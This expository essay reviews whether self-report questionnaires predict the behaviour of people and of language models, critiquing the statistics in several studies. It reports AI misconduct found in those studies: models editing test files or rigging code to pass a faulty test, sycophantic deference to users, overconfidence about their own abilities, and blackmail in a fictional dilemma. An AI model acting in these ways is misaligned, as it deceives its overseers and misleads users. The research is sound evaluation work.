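In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, yet only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask each one whether it would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

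The study has weaknesses. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the front desk, and the question was about Chinese guests in general rather than a particular couple travelling with an American professor. Nearly every establishment served the couple, so LaPiere could not test whether the most hostile replies came from the places most likely to refuse. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that psychologists misread him, and that the gap he found was between people's real attitudes, meaning their tendencies to act in a certain way, and what a questionnaire measures.

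Studies that did calculate correlations also found that attitudes predicted behaviour poorly. Armitage and Christian describe a 1937 study in which Stephen Corey used an established and reliable attitude scale and found a correlation with behaviour of only .02. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen studies and concluded that the correlations were rarely above .30.

### Matching the question to the behaviour

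Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, argued that the size of the correlation between answers and behaviour depends on how well the question matches the behaviour. They described both by their action, target, context and time. In the studies they reviewed, attitudes were strongly related to behaviour only when at least the action and the target matched.

Many earlier researchers used a general attitude, such as an attitude to religion, to predict a specific act, such as going to church. People can skip church for reasons that have little to do with religion. Armitage and Christian's example of a better-matched question specifies an action (exercise), a target (fitness), a context (the gym) and a time (the coming week). Context seems to matter for moral questions too. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites research in which people's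 answers about a hypothetical moral problem differed more from their actual behaviour when the description gave less context.

Ajzen later developed the theory of planned behaviour, in which the best predictor of an action is the intention to do it. That intention depends on the person's attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel to do it, and their belief that they can do it, which is close to self-efficacy in students. A meta-analysis by Armitage and Conner found that intention correlated about .47 with behaviour, so the two share about 22% of their variance. By comparison, correlations between broad personality traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed .20.

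Questions about one specific behaviour predict it better, but an answer about going to the gym next week is little help in predicting diet or smoking. Somebody who wants to predict many behaviours therefore needs many questionnaires.

### Specific questions for language models

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues applied the theory to 11 models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team overlaps with that of Han and colleagues, whose Big Five scores had mostly failed to predict behaviour, and it used similar tasks. For each task, the researchers wrote 13 statements that the model rated from 1 to 7. Every statement concerned one of two strategies:

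| Behaviour | What the model had to do | The two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Answer 30 factual questions and state its confidence twice | Matching confidence to accuracy, or keeping confidence stable |
| Sycophancy | Answer 52 moral dilemmas, then answer again after the user suggests the opposite | Independent judgement, or deferring to the user when uncertain |
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, in 20 rounds | Avoiding losses, or seeking gains |
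| Implicit bias | Assign words like "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, such as Black and White | Unbiased sorting, or fast and intuitive sorting |

One statement for the card game specified the action ("I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently"), the context (that game) and the time (the next 20 rounds). A typical Big Five item, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", specifies none of these.

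The researchers ran each model with 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed for each of the two strategies, which gave 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per model and task. They scored the behaviour by how well it fitted the strategy in the statements. They then calculated the correlation between self-report and behaviour within each model and averaged it over the models.

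When the questionnaire and the task were in the same session, the specific questions predicted three of the four behaviours. For honesty, questions about whether the strategy was a good one correlated .67 with behaviour, and questions about intention correlated .56. Intention correlated .47 with behaviour for sycophancy and .22 for risk-taking. The highest correlation for any Big Five trait on these tasks was .07. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour, three were significant, and only one was in the expected direction.

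Kocielnik and colleagues report an average correlation of .40 for the specific questions on these three tasks and call this human-level. The comparison is misleading because the human figure of .47 comes from comparing different people, whereas the .40 comes from comparing runs of the same model. The theory also did less well than the headline figures suggest. The researchers expected felt social pressure to be the part of the theory most relevant to sycophancy, but questions about pressure correlated only .19 with behaviour.

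Averages also hide large differences between models. Across all four tasks, the correlation was .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and -.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same developer.

### When the questionnaire stays in the conversation

In the same session, the questionnaire and the model's answers remain in its context during the task, so statements about avoiding losses can prompt it to avoid losses. The table gives average behaviour after different questionnaires.

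| Questionnaire earlier in the session | Cards turned over | Switched to the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 55% |
| About avoiding losses, or independent judgement | 8.1 | 0% |
| About seeking gains, or deferring to the user | 18.9 | 43% |
| Big Five | 13.2 | 17% |

Statements about seeking gains doubled the number of cards. Statements about independent judgement eliminated sycophancy, and even statements about deferring to the user slightly reduced it. More surprisingly, the Big Five questionnaire changed both the number of cards and sycophancy, although it mentions neither.

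*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) also suggests that the conversation has a large influence on models' answers. Ozer and Nti gave seven models 27 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They measured impatience as the rate at which a reward loses value when it is delayed. Adding a sentence about being under pressure raised this rate 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when the model had already answered the same questions without that sentence. Ozer and Nti think models interpret a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

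To remove this influence, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated their study with the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions. To check how stable each measure was, they also correlated each model's self-reports across the two versions of the study, under the same settings, and did the same for its behaviour.

| Behaviour | Self-report and behaviour, same session | Self-report and behaviour, separate sessions | Stability of self-report | Stability of behaviour |
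|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | -.07 | .59 | -.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | -.59 | -.66 | .52 | .98 |

Most of the relation for honesty remained, but the one for sycophancy disappeared. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66) still had a clearly positive correlation. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from .72 to -.14.

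The stability figures help to explain the result for sycophancy. Models gave fairly similar answers about deferring to users in both versions, but their behaviour in one version was unrelated to their behaviour in the other, because the questionnaire changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 hardly ever switched after questions about independent judgement, but switched in most dilemmas without them.

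For risk-taking, by contrast, the correlation of .12 could partly reflect noisy measurement. The researchers describe self-reports as highly consistent on all four tasks, but the self-report stability of .23 for risk-taking is low. If we treat the two stabilities as reliabilities, even a perfect relation would appear as a correlation of only √(.23 × .41), or about .31.

Users don't normally give a chatbot a questionnaire before they ask for advice, so the separate-session results are the relevant ones for predicting its behaviour. A safety test in a single session could have led testers to certify some of these models as resistant to flattery when they usually gave in to it.

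The researchers also tried to give the models a more stable identity, using 30 personas such as a former Olympic discus thrower. This made the self-reports more consistent between sessions. But the separate-session correlation for honesty fell to .38, the one for sycophancy rose only to .09, and none of the nine models that had lost the overall relation between self-reports and behaviour regained it.

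### What the correlations consist of

Each correlation combines a model's answers about two strategies. For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the model's 54 data points mostly form two clusters, one for each strategy, and within each cluster there is little relation between answers and behaviour. The correlation therefore mainly shows whether the model's behaviour better fitted the strategy it rated higher, which is closer to one comparison per model than to 54.

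The design also gives the specific questions an advantage over the Big Five, whose items are the same every time. The wording of the specific questions changes with the strategy, and in a shared session the behaviour can change with it. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and defend it because they wanted to test specific wording. Even so, some of the difference in the results may come from having two opposite versions of one questionnaire rather than from better measurement.

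As a check, the researchers tested whether matched pairs of runs that differed more in self-report also differed more in behaviour. The correlation rose from .22 to .46 for risk-taking but fell from .47 to -.02 for sycophancy. Risk-taking was also the only task in which self-report and behaviour were related within each strategy. The correlation for risk-taking, though the smallest of the three positive ones, is therefore the best supported, at least within a session.

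Honesty has no clean check of this kind, because matching confidence to accuracy is not the opposite of keeping confidence stable, and the researchers measured the two with different outcomes. The way they converted those outcomes into a common score may affect which strategy a model's behaviour fits better, which makes the surviving .53 less convincing.

Using separate sessions also makes it hard to detect consistent differences between runs, because most of the 27 settings differ only in temperature and random seed, and a chance event in one session has no effect on the next.

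### The negative result for implicit bias

For implicit bias, intention correlated -.59 with behaviour. The scoring can produce a negative correlation without any change in behaviour, so this result does not by itself show that models become more biased when they are more determined to be fair. Suppose a model sorts words in a stereotyped way every time, with a bias score of .8 out of 1. Its behaviour then fits the intuitive strategy at .8 and the unbiased strategy at .2. If it rates its intention to be unbiased at 6 and its intention to be intuitive at 3, the correlation between intention and behaviour is -1.

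Something close to this probably happened. Changing the strategy in the questions moved the self-reports about four times as much as it moved the behaviour, in standard deviations. When the researchers compared matched pairs using the raw bias scores, the correlation was .16 instead of -.59.

Kocielnik and colleagues nevertheless say that theory predicts the negative correlation. They point out that people who try hard to suppress a prejudice sometimes show more of it on an implicit test. But they also report that people's stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation, between about .15 and .25, and only occasionally a negative one. They describe the task as a control that specific questions should not predict, because implicit bias is involuntary. By that reasoning, a correlation near zero would also have supported the theory.

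The label also affects the overall result. The researchers count 41 of 77 correlations between specific questions and behaviour as significant and in the predicted direction, and eight of those 41 are negative correlations for implicit bias.

The comparison with people is also doubtful because the usual human test measures how fast people sort words, which is hard to control, whereas the models wrote down which group each word belonged to. The results do not show that the models were trying to suppress anything. A simpler interpretation is that they endorsed unbiased sorting and then sorted words in a stereotyped way. A developer would want to know about this gap between what models say and what they do, but it does not show that a higher self-report predicts more bias.

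### Whether specific questions can rank models

All the correlations in the tables are within models, so a company cannot use them to judge which of two models is more sycophantic. Kocielnik and colleagues also report how the models' average intentions were related to their average behaviour when both came from the same session. The standardized coefficient was .24 for risk-taking, .16 for sycophancy, .13 for honesty and -.03 for implicit bias, and only the first was significant. In an appendix, Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports are useful for choosing between models, but these figures hardly support that.

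A Big Five trait did better on one of these comparisons. Models that rated themselves as more neurotic turned over fewer cards, with a coefficient of .63. But this was one of eight such comparisons among only 11 models, and the other significant result was in the opposite direction to the one predicted, so the neuroticism result could well be due to chance.

With separate sessions, the between-model coefficients for risk-taking, sycophancy and implicit bias are all 0.00. The scoring seems to make this inevitable. A model whose behaviour fits avoiding losses at .7 fits seeking gains at .3, and another model might score .4 and .6, but both average .5 whatever they do in the card game. To test the ranking, the researchers would need to compare, for example, how strongly each model favours avoiding losses over seeking gains with the number of cards it turns over.

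Ozer and Nti did compare models, using questions about shortcuts at work. Seven models each responded to 200 dilemmas that offered an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. In half of the dilemmas, the researchers told the model to assume human impulses like stress and self-preservation. In a separate experiment, the models worked on 20 small programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. The researchers told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They counted a model as cheating if it edited the test file or changed its program to pass the faulty test.

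Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas. The two Claude models then never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120. Across five models at three levels of pressure, stated willingness and cheating had a rank correlation of .30, which was not significant. With two more models, the correlation was .08.

These questions were more specific than a personality item, but they did not match the behaviour closely. Skipping a failing test is a different action from changing a program to satisfy a faulty one. The instructions for the programming tasks also left some doubt about what mattered most. When the researchers stated explicitly that the specification took priority, none of the 280 attempts involved cheating. Uncertainty does not fully explain the cheating, since the models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97%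 of the cases where they cheated, and called the approach a hack or cheating in about a third. But a closely matched question might still have distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the Claude models.

Different models would also have to give different answers to such a question. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models stated their commitment to following a set of rules. All three expressed strong or absolute commitment in every run, with average ratings between 4.90 and 4.98. Under pressure, they followed the rules in 93.8% to 97.1% of runs. Answers this similar could not have predicted even these small differences. The researchers suggest that asking about particular scenarios might work better, but they did not test this.

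In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had nine models predict how often they would behave in a certain way in different situations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. They then correlated each model's predictions with its measured rates. Across nine sets of tests, the average correlation was .04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and .24 when they also saw the exact test questions. Predictions of how capable AI agents in general would behave on the same questions correlated about as well with the measured rates (.28).

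## Does a model's stated ability predict its test results?

Nobody appears to have given many models both a scale with items such as "I enjoy mathematics" and a mathematics test, then correlated the scores across models. That would be the closest equivalent to research on students. Ciringione, Franchino and colleagues (2025), in *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students*, gave a mathematics anxiety scale to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, each of which answered as 300 imaginary psychology undergraduates, but neither model took a mathematics test. The researchers compared the anxiety scores with the words that respondents associated with "math" and "anxiety". These associations helped to predict anxiety in real students, but not in the simulated ones.

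### Motivation to do a task

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) came closest to asking models about enjoyment. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, "How motivated are you to do the following task?" for each of 1,305 short tasks. The models answered on a scale from 0 to 100. They did the tasks in a separate session, and another language model graded the results. Within each model, motivation ratings correlated .33 on average with graded performance across tasks. The correlation was .41 when the models gave their ratings after doing the tasks.

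These correlations are about as large as those between students' self-beliefs and achievement, but the inclusion of impossible tasks may explain them. No chatbot can perform physical actions, for example, or finish counting from 1 to 1 billion. A model that identifies such a task as impossible will probably give it a low rating, and a grader will probably give the attempt a low mark. The category of task alone explained 68% of the variance in the ratings. Nahum and colleagues do not report the correlation within categories, which would show whether motivation ratings also predict marks among tasks of the same kind.

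They also tested what happens when motivation changes. A prompt that called the task pointless lowered both reported motivation and performance. Encouragement and promises of money reliably raised reported motivation, but their effects on performance were mixed. Models can therefore report more motivation without doing better, much as a programme can raise pupils' self-beliefs without raising their marks.

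### General self-efficacy

In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) asked about ability instead. They gave the General Self-Efficacy Scale to ten models, ranging from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to the small Qwen3-4B. The scale has ten items about coping with difficulties, such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort". Each is rated from 1 to 4, so totals run from 10 to 40. The models completed the scale under four conditions: with no task beforehand, after three mathematics questions, after three common-sense questions, and after summarising three texts.

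Each model answered three times in each condition, and 95% of the item scores were identical all three times. The answers were much less stable between conditions. Qwen3-30B scored 10, the lowest possible total, with no task beforehand and 30 after the mathematics questions. Across the ten models, the totals in these two conditions correlate at only about .06, mostly because of Qwen3-30B. Without it, the correlation is about .6.

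The score of 10 had little to do with ability. Qwen3-30B denied that a program can make an "effort", whereas GPT-5 applied the word to its own processing. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's policy on describing the model in human terms could produce such differences. Nearly all the models also gave the lowest rating to a statement about getting one's way when somebody objects. A well-behaved assistant would probably deny that statement however capable it was.

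All ten models answered every mathematics and common-sense question correctly. Their self-efficacy totals after these questions ranged from 18 to 31, but no correlation with accuracy could be computed because accuracy did not vary. The summaries did vary in quality. Grok 4, which had the highest total in the summary condition, left out details that some models with lower totals included. But this is weak evidence about validity, because there were only three summaries per model, each marked only as acceptable or not.

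Jackson and colleagues also mention results from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where a Gemini model did best and a Grok model scored below 5%. In their own study, Gemini had the lowest self-efficacy after the mathematics questions and Grok the highest. Higher self-efficacy may go with worse performance, but two models are far too few to show this, and the versions that took the olympiad may differ from those in the study.

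### Restriction of range

A correlation shrinks when respondents differ less on one of the two measures, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. The perfect scores are the extreme case because they don't differ at all.

Suppose self-belief and test scores correlate .35 in a varied group, which is roughly the average correlation among students. If we express both in standard deviations, self-belief is the sum of .35 times the test score and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − .35²), or about .94.

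Now take a group whose test scores are only 30% as spread out. The standard deviation of the first part falls to .35 × .30 = .105, but the second part still varies as much as before. The correlation is the spread of the first part divided by the total spread:

r = .105 / √(.105² + .94²) = .11

The shared variance has fallen from 12% to about 1%, although the link between ability and self-belief has not changed. A researcher would need about 60 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .35, and about 630 for one of .11. With no spread at all, the formula gives a correlation of zero, but the correlation in the data is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero.

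Harder questions can restore the spread of test scores, but models' self-ratings may also be too similar to rank them. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, such as competent and incompetent. In their detailed comparison of eight models, nearly all rated themselves close to the competent and knowledgeable ends.

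Some open models were exceptions. Llama 4's most prominent traits included "incompetent", and Qwen3-14B's included "low IQ". These don't look like accurate self-assessments, because the same models gave inconsistent answers. Llama 4 called itself kind and respectful but also traitorous. Prama and colleagues checked whether each model's traits went together as they do in people's ratings of fictional characters. The correlation was between .76 and .87 for the closed models and only .08 for Llama 4.

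Self-rated competence could correlate with test scores even if no model could judge its own ability. This would happen if weaker models answered more haphazardly, which would pull their self-ratings towards the middle of the scale, while stronger models consistently called themselves competent. The archetypes study cannot test this because it did not measure performance. It compares the self-ratings with reported incidents, such as a lawyer's brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented.

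### Requests beyond a model's abilities

An earlier study, *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), used more specific questions. Its six-item questionnaire covered kinds of request that a language model could not handle well or at all, such as retrieving live data or processing sound and images. Nine models rated their confidence in handling each kind from 0 to 100. The researchers then sent them more than 900 requests of these kinds and recorded how often the models answered without admitting a limitation.

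GPT-4's ratings roughly matched its answers. Mixtral 8x7B reported no confidence in handling images and other sensory data, but answered over half of such requests as if it could handle them. Some models also gave inconsistent ratings when the researchers reversed the statements. A model that is 100% confident that it can do something should be 0% confident that it cannot, but for ChatGPT and Mistral 7B, the agreement between ratings of the two versions was close to zero.

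These models are now old, and current chatbots could fulfil several of the requests that were beyond them. The study also measured conduct more than ability, since it recorded whether a model admitted a limitation rather than how well it did on a test. It is still a useful early example of a well-matched comparison, because the questionnaire and the requests covered the same six categories.

### Ratings of single answers

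The best evidence about stated ability comes from asking models to rate individual answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on 38 tasks, from naming chemical elements to very hard examination questions. After each answer, the model gave seven ratings from 1 to 10. Four concerned competence: its effort, its understanding of the problem, its ability to solve it, and its confidence that the answer was correct. The other three concerned feelings and goals: how pleasant the task was, how much it had helped the model's self-esteem, and how much it had helped the model reach its goals.

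The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each rating predicted success. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of .5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For example, suppose a model rates its three correct answers 9, 8 and 6, and its two wrong answers 8 and 5. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer has the higher rating in four, the lower rating in one, and the same rating in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = .75. Subtracting 3 from every rating would not change the AUROC, so, like a correlation, it is not affected by a general tendency to give high or low ratings.

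Effort was most often the best predictor, with high effort indicating a wrong answer. The table gives average AUROCs for some kinds of task. The researchers sorted the tasks in five ways, so the categories overlap.

| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best single rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | .83 | .68 | .86 (ability) |
| Procedural knowledge | .68 | .77 | .77 (effort) |
| Mathematical reasoning | .59 | .62 | .62 (effort) |
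| Causal reasoning | .59 | .54 | .60 (understanding) |
| Average of all 17 categories | .66 | .68 | .71 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasise larger gains over confidence, averaging 7 to 10 percentage points, but those figures use whichever rating turned out best for each model. Always using effort instead of confidence would gain only about two points on average over the 17 categories, and would do much worse on questions of fact. Even the best rating was only modestly useful for mathematical reasoning.

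Adding the ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goals to confidence improved the predictions very little. These are the ratings most like "I enjoy mathematics". Students' enjoyment of a subject likewise predicts their achievement less well than their beliefs about their ability do. The result for models also casts some doubt on the motivation study, where similar ratings seemed to predict performance but some of the tasks were obviously unsuitable.

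A model could produce useful ratings just by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about its own answer. The 12 models largely agreed about which tasks took the most effort, which is consistent with this explanation. To test it, the researchers controlled for difficulty ratings from an outside source. They measured what each self-rating then added using a pseudo-R², an index of how much better a statistical model fits the data. On the hard tasks, effort ratings added .083 when the researchers controlled only for prompt and response length, but about .006 when they controlled for difficulty. For confidence ratings, the figures were .067 and .010.

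The ratings therefore seem to reflect mostly how difficult the question is, and effort's advantage over confidence disappears once difficulty is known. Bhattacharyya and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the competence ratings largely keep their predictive value. That conclusion seems too generous, though the ratings do still add a little to the prediction. They are useful to a user with no other measure of difficulty, whether or not any part of them rests on introspection.

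### Ratings given before the answer

A rating given after an answer can come too late. A hospital might want to know in advance which questions to send to a doctor, and attitude questionnaires are also meant to predict future results. In a second experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore had six models rate their confidence, effort or ability, or all three, before either answering the hard questions or abstaining.

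To see how informative these ratings were, the researchers used them to rank the questions from most to least promising. They calculated accuracy on the top-ranked questions, recalculated it as they added questions further down the list, and averaged the results. If the ratings were uninformative, this average would be about equal to the model's accuracy on all the questions.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Ranked by confidence | Ranked by effort | Ranked by all three |
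|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | .39 | .59 | .58 | .62 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | .28 | .52 | .49 | .51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .38 | .57 | .57 | .62 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | .52 | .66 | .72 | .71 |
| Qwen3 30B | .28 | .58 | .53 | .61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .27 | .39 | .44 | .50 |

All the rankings beat the first column by a wide margin, so the ratings predict success in advance. Effort no longer has a clear advantage over confidence, which did better for four of the six models. Recognising the type of question could again explain much of the result. GPT 5.2 mini got 74% of the causal reasoning questions right but only 9% of the hardest science questions, so a ranking that only put causal reasoning above the hardest science would score quite well.

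The models also differed in how they used their ratings. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet considered all three before deciding whether to answer, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 41.5%, compared with 32.2% when it could abstain but gave no ratings. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly ever abstained, and its accuracy rose only from 52.5% to 53.2%, although its ratings would have been a good guide to which questions to skip.

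### Whether stated confidence is accurate

Confidence can also be too high or too low overall. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it rates as 70% likely to be correct are correct. Calibration and AUROC measure different things. A model that gets half its answers right and rates its confidence in every answer at 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

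Language models are often overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported an average confidence of 88% and became more overconfident as questions got harder. Their confidence still had a strong positive relation to their accuracy, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and those given more time to reason were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always.

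Some recent models are well calibrated on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points. The average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. But *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested the same model on questions that it had to research, and found that it was right only about 82% of the time when it reported confidence of around 98%. On these questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

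GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse at forecasting its success on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had the Ultra version choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average forecast was 62%, but it settled about 10% of them. Its Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was .351, while a forecast of 50% for every conjecture would have scored .25.

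The selection of conjectures explains part of this failure. Any noisy set of forecasts includes some that are too high by chance, and choosing the problems with the highest forecasts picks out many of those. The result therefore doesn't measure how overconfident the model would be about a random sample of conjectures. But selection seems unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points, and people who asked a model which problems to attempt would select them in the same way.

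Calibration also depends on the material. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), models judged whether texts contained various kinds of factual error. For one group of judges, differences between datasets accounted for 58% of the variance in overconfidence, and differences between models accounted for 15%. A developer who measures calibration on one task therefore cannot assume that it holds for another.

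### Comparing answers and comparing respondents

In both students and models, judgements about single answers seem to predict results better than general judgements. Students' confidence ratings correlate more strongly with achievement than their broader self-beliefs. Models' ratings of their own answers usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance, whereas their general self-efficacy has no clear relation to performance. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behaviour better when they saw the exact test questions.

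But the evidence for models is weaker than this suggests. The general scale could hardly have predicted differences in test results, because the ten models did equally well on the mathematics and common-sense questions. No study seems to have compared a general scale, a scale about one subject and ratings of single answers with the same test results for the same models.

The two bodies of research also measure different relations. A correlation of .45 to .65 between students' confidence and their scores mainly shows that more confident students do better than less confident ones. An AUROC measures how well one model's ratings separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. The study of AI-generated portraits reports both kinds of result. Among 1,667 people, those who were more confident in their ability to spot fakes tended to be more accurate (rank correlation .38). The study also reports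 how much more confident the models were when they were correct than when they were wrong. This difference was close to zero for most of the June models and at most 12.4 points for the July ones.

As with attitude scores within and between countries, confidence ratings that separate each model's right answers from its wrong ones may not rank the models correctly by accuracy. Two models could both have a perfect AUROC of 1, yet the one with fewer correct answers could be more confident on average.

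Models differ in how confident they say they are. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text and state their confidence. The Claude models were right more often than their stated confidence implied, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), average confidence differed reliably between six models, but for five of them, stated confidence did not usefully indicate which answers were correct.

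Bhattacharyya and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about differences between models. On the easier tasks, larger models rated their ability higher (correlation with size .46) and their effort lower (-.45). On the hard tasks, these correlations weakened to .20 and -.25, and confidence was almost unrelated to size (-.08). Larger models usually do better on tests, so ability ratings might rank models by test performance to some extent, but these correlations are with size rather than test scores.

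These results support using a model's ratings to decide which of its answers a person should check, but not using self-ratings to choose between models. A company that wants to compare how well two models do mathematics can give both a mathematics test.

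## How does a model's self-report differ from a student's?

Questionnaires often predict students' achievement weakly too, but some causes of the poor results for language models are specific to models. Students are separate people who have each formed an opinion of themselves. With a model, researchers have to decide what counts as one respondent, and the developer may have trained the model on descriptions of itself.

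### Who the respondent is

When 30 pupils fill in a questionnaire, their scores differ mainly because the pupils differ. The reason 30 sets of answers from language models differ depends on what counts as a respondent.

| One respondent is | Why the scores differ | What a correlation with behaviour can show |
|---|---|---|
| A model, meaning one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Training data, post-training and size | Whether the questionnaire can rank models |
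| A run of one model | Chance in the choice of tokens | Whether the answers in a session affect what the model does later in it |
| A persona | The character description in the prompt | Whether the model plays a character consistently |

Repeated runs of one model are the least like pupils. A pupil's questionnaire and mathematics test are connected because she completed both. If a researcher gives one model a questionnaire 30 times and a card game 30 times, always with the same prompts and in separate sessions, the seventh questionnaire is no more connected to the seventh game than to the eighth. The expected correlation across runs is therefore zero, even if the model describes itself perfectly.

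Personas add differences between respondents, but the prompt may supply very few. In the study by Ciringione and colleagues, two groups of Italian psychology students rated their mathematics anxiety and wrote the first three words that came to mind for each word on a list that included "math" and "anxiety". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did the same tasks as imaginary students. The prompt gave each one a gender, an age, a year of study and a socio-economic background, but no marks or experiences with mathematics.

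The researchers counted how many words each respondent linked with "anxiety". They then tested how well these links and similar measures, such as how positively respondents rated the two words, predicted anxiety scores.

| Respondents | Average anxiety score | Standard deviation of scores | Standard deviation of links with "anxiety" | Variance in scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 students | 48.8 | 13.2 | 1.91 | 24% |
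| 57 students | 51.8 | 16.8 | 2.89 | 35% |
| 300 GPT-3.5 personas | 74.4 | 5.5 | 0.59 | 3% |
| 300 GPT-4o personas | 62.2 | 8.9 | 0.54 | 7% |

GPT-3.5's imaginary students were far more anxious than the real ones. Three quarters of them scored 71 or more, while three quarters of the real students scored below 57 in the first group and below 64 in the second. Yet the imaginary students, even the most anxious half, rated "math" positively on the whole, whereas real students rated it negatively.

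Ciringione and colleagues conclude that the models lack the emotional experience that connects anxiety with other ideas in people's memories. For GPT-4o, however, restriction of range explains part of the contrast. The number of links with "anxiety" correlated .42 with anxiety scores in the first group of students and only .13 among GPT-4o's personas, but the personas also differed much less in their number of links. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviation of the scores and dividing by that of the links shows that each extra link went with 2.9 more points of anxiety for the students (.42 × 13.2 / 1.91) and 2.1 for the personas (.13 × 8.9 / 0.54). The second figure is imprecise, and GPT-3.5's personas showed no clear relation. Still, the 7% may understate how much GPT-4o's associations had to do with its anxiety scores.

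The researchers created 300 personas per model, partly to compensate for how little the personas varied. A larger sample makes the estimated correlation more precise, but it doesn't make the respondents vary more.

### Where the answers come from

A student who rates the statement "I am good at mathematics" can draw on her marks, her lessons and how her classmates are doing. Comparing herself with classmates causes reference bias, but her marks depend partly on her mathematical ability. A model normally has no record of its own test results when it answers. It has learned from its training text how people and AI systems describe themselves, and post-training changes how it describes itself.

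Developers can also write a model's self-description and train the model on it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained experimental versions of Claude on documents about the character the company wants Claude to have. Some stated what Claude prefers or tends to do. Pupils also hear descriptions of themselves from parents and teachers, but these usually concern things the pupils have already done.

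Such a description can become true because the model has learned it. One of the researchers' tests put the model in a fictional dilemma where it could blackmail somebody. Training on the documents and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they first learn from different documents about how they should behave. Among pupils, by contrast, self-belief seems to have only a small effect on later achievement.

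Kutasov and colleagues also found that, among their experimental versions of Claude, those that gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values and beliefs tended to blackmail less. This seems to favour self-reports, since it is a correlation between models, which is what a buyer needs. But the versions differed mainly in how much of the new material they had learned from, and that affected both the answers and the blackmail. The result therefore does not show that the same questions could rank models from different developers, and neither does a correlation across personas.

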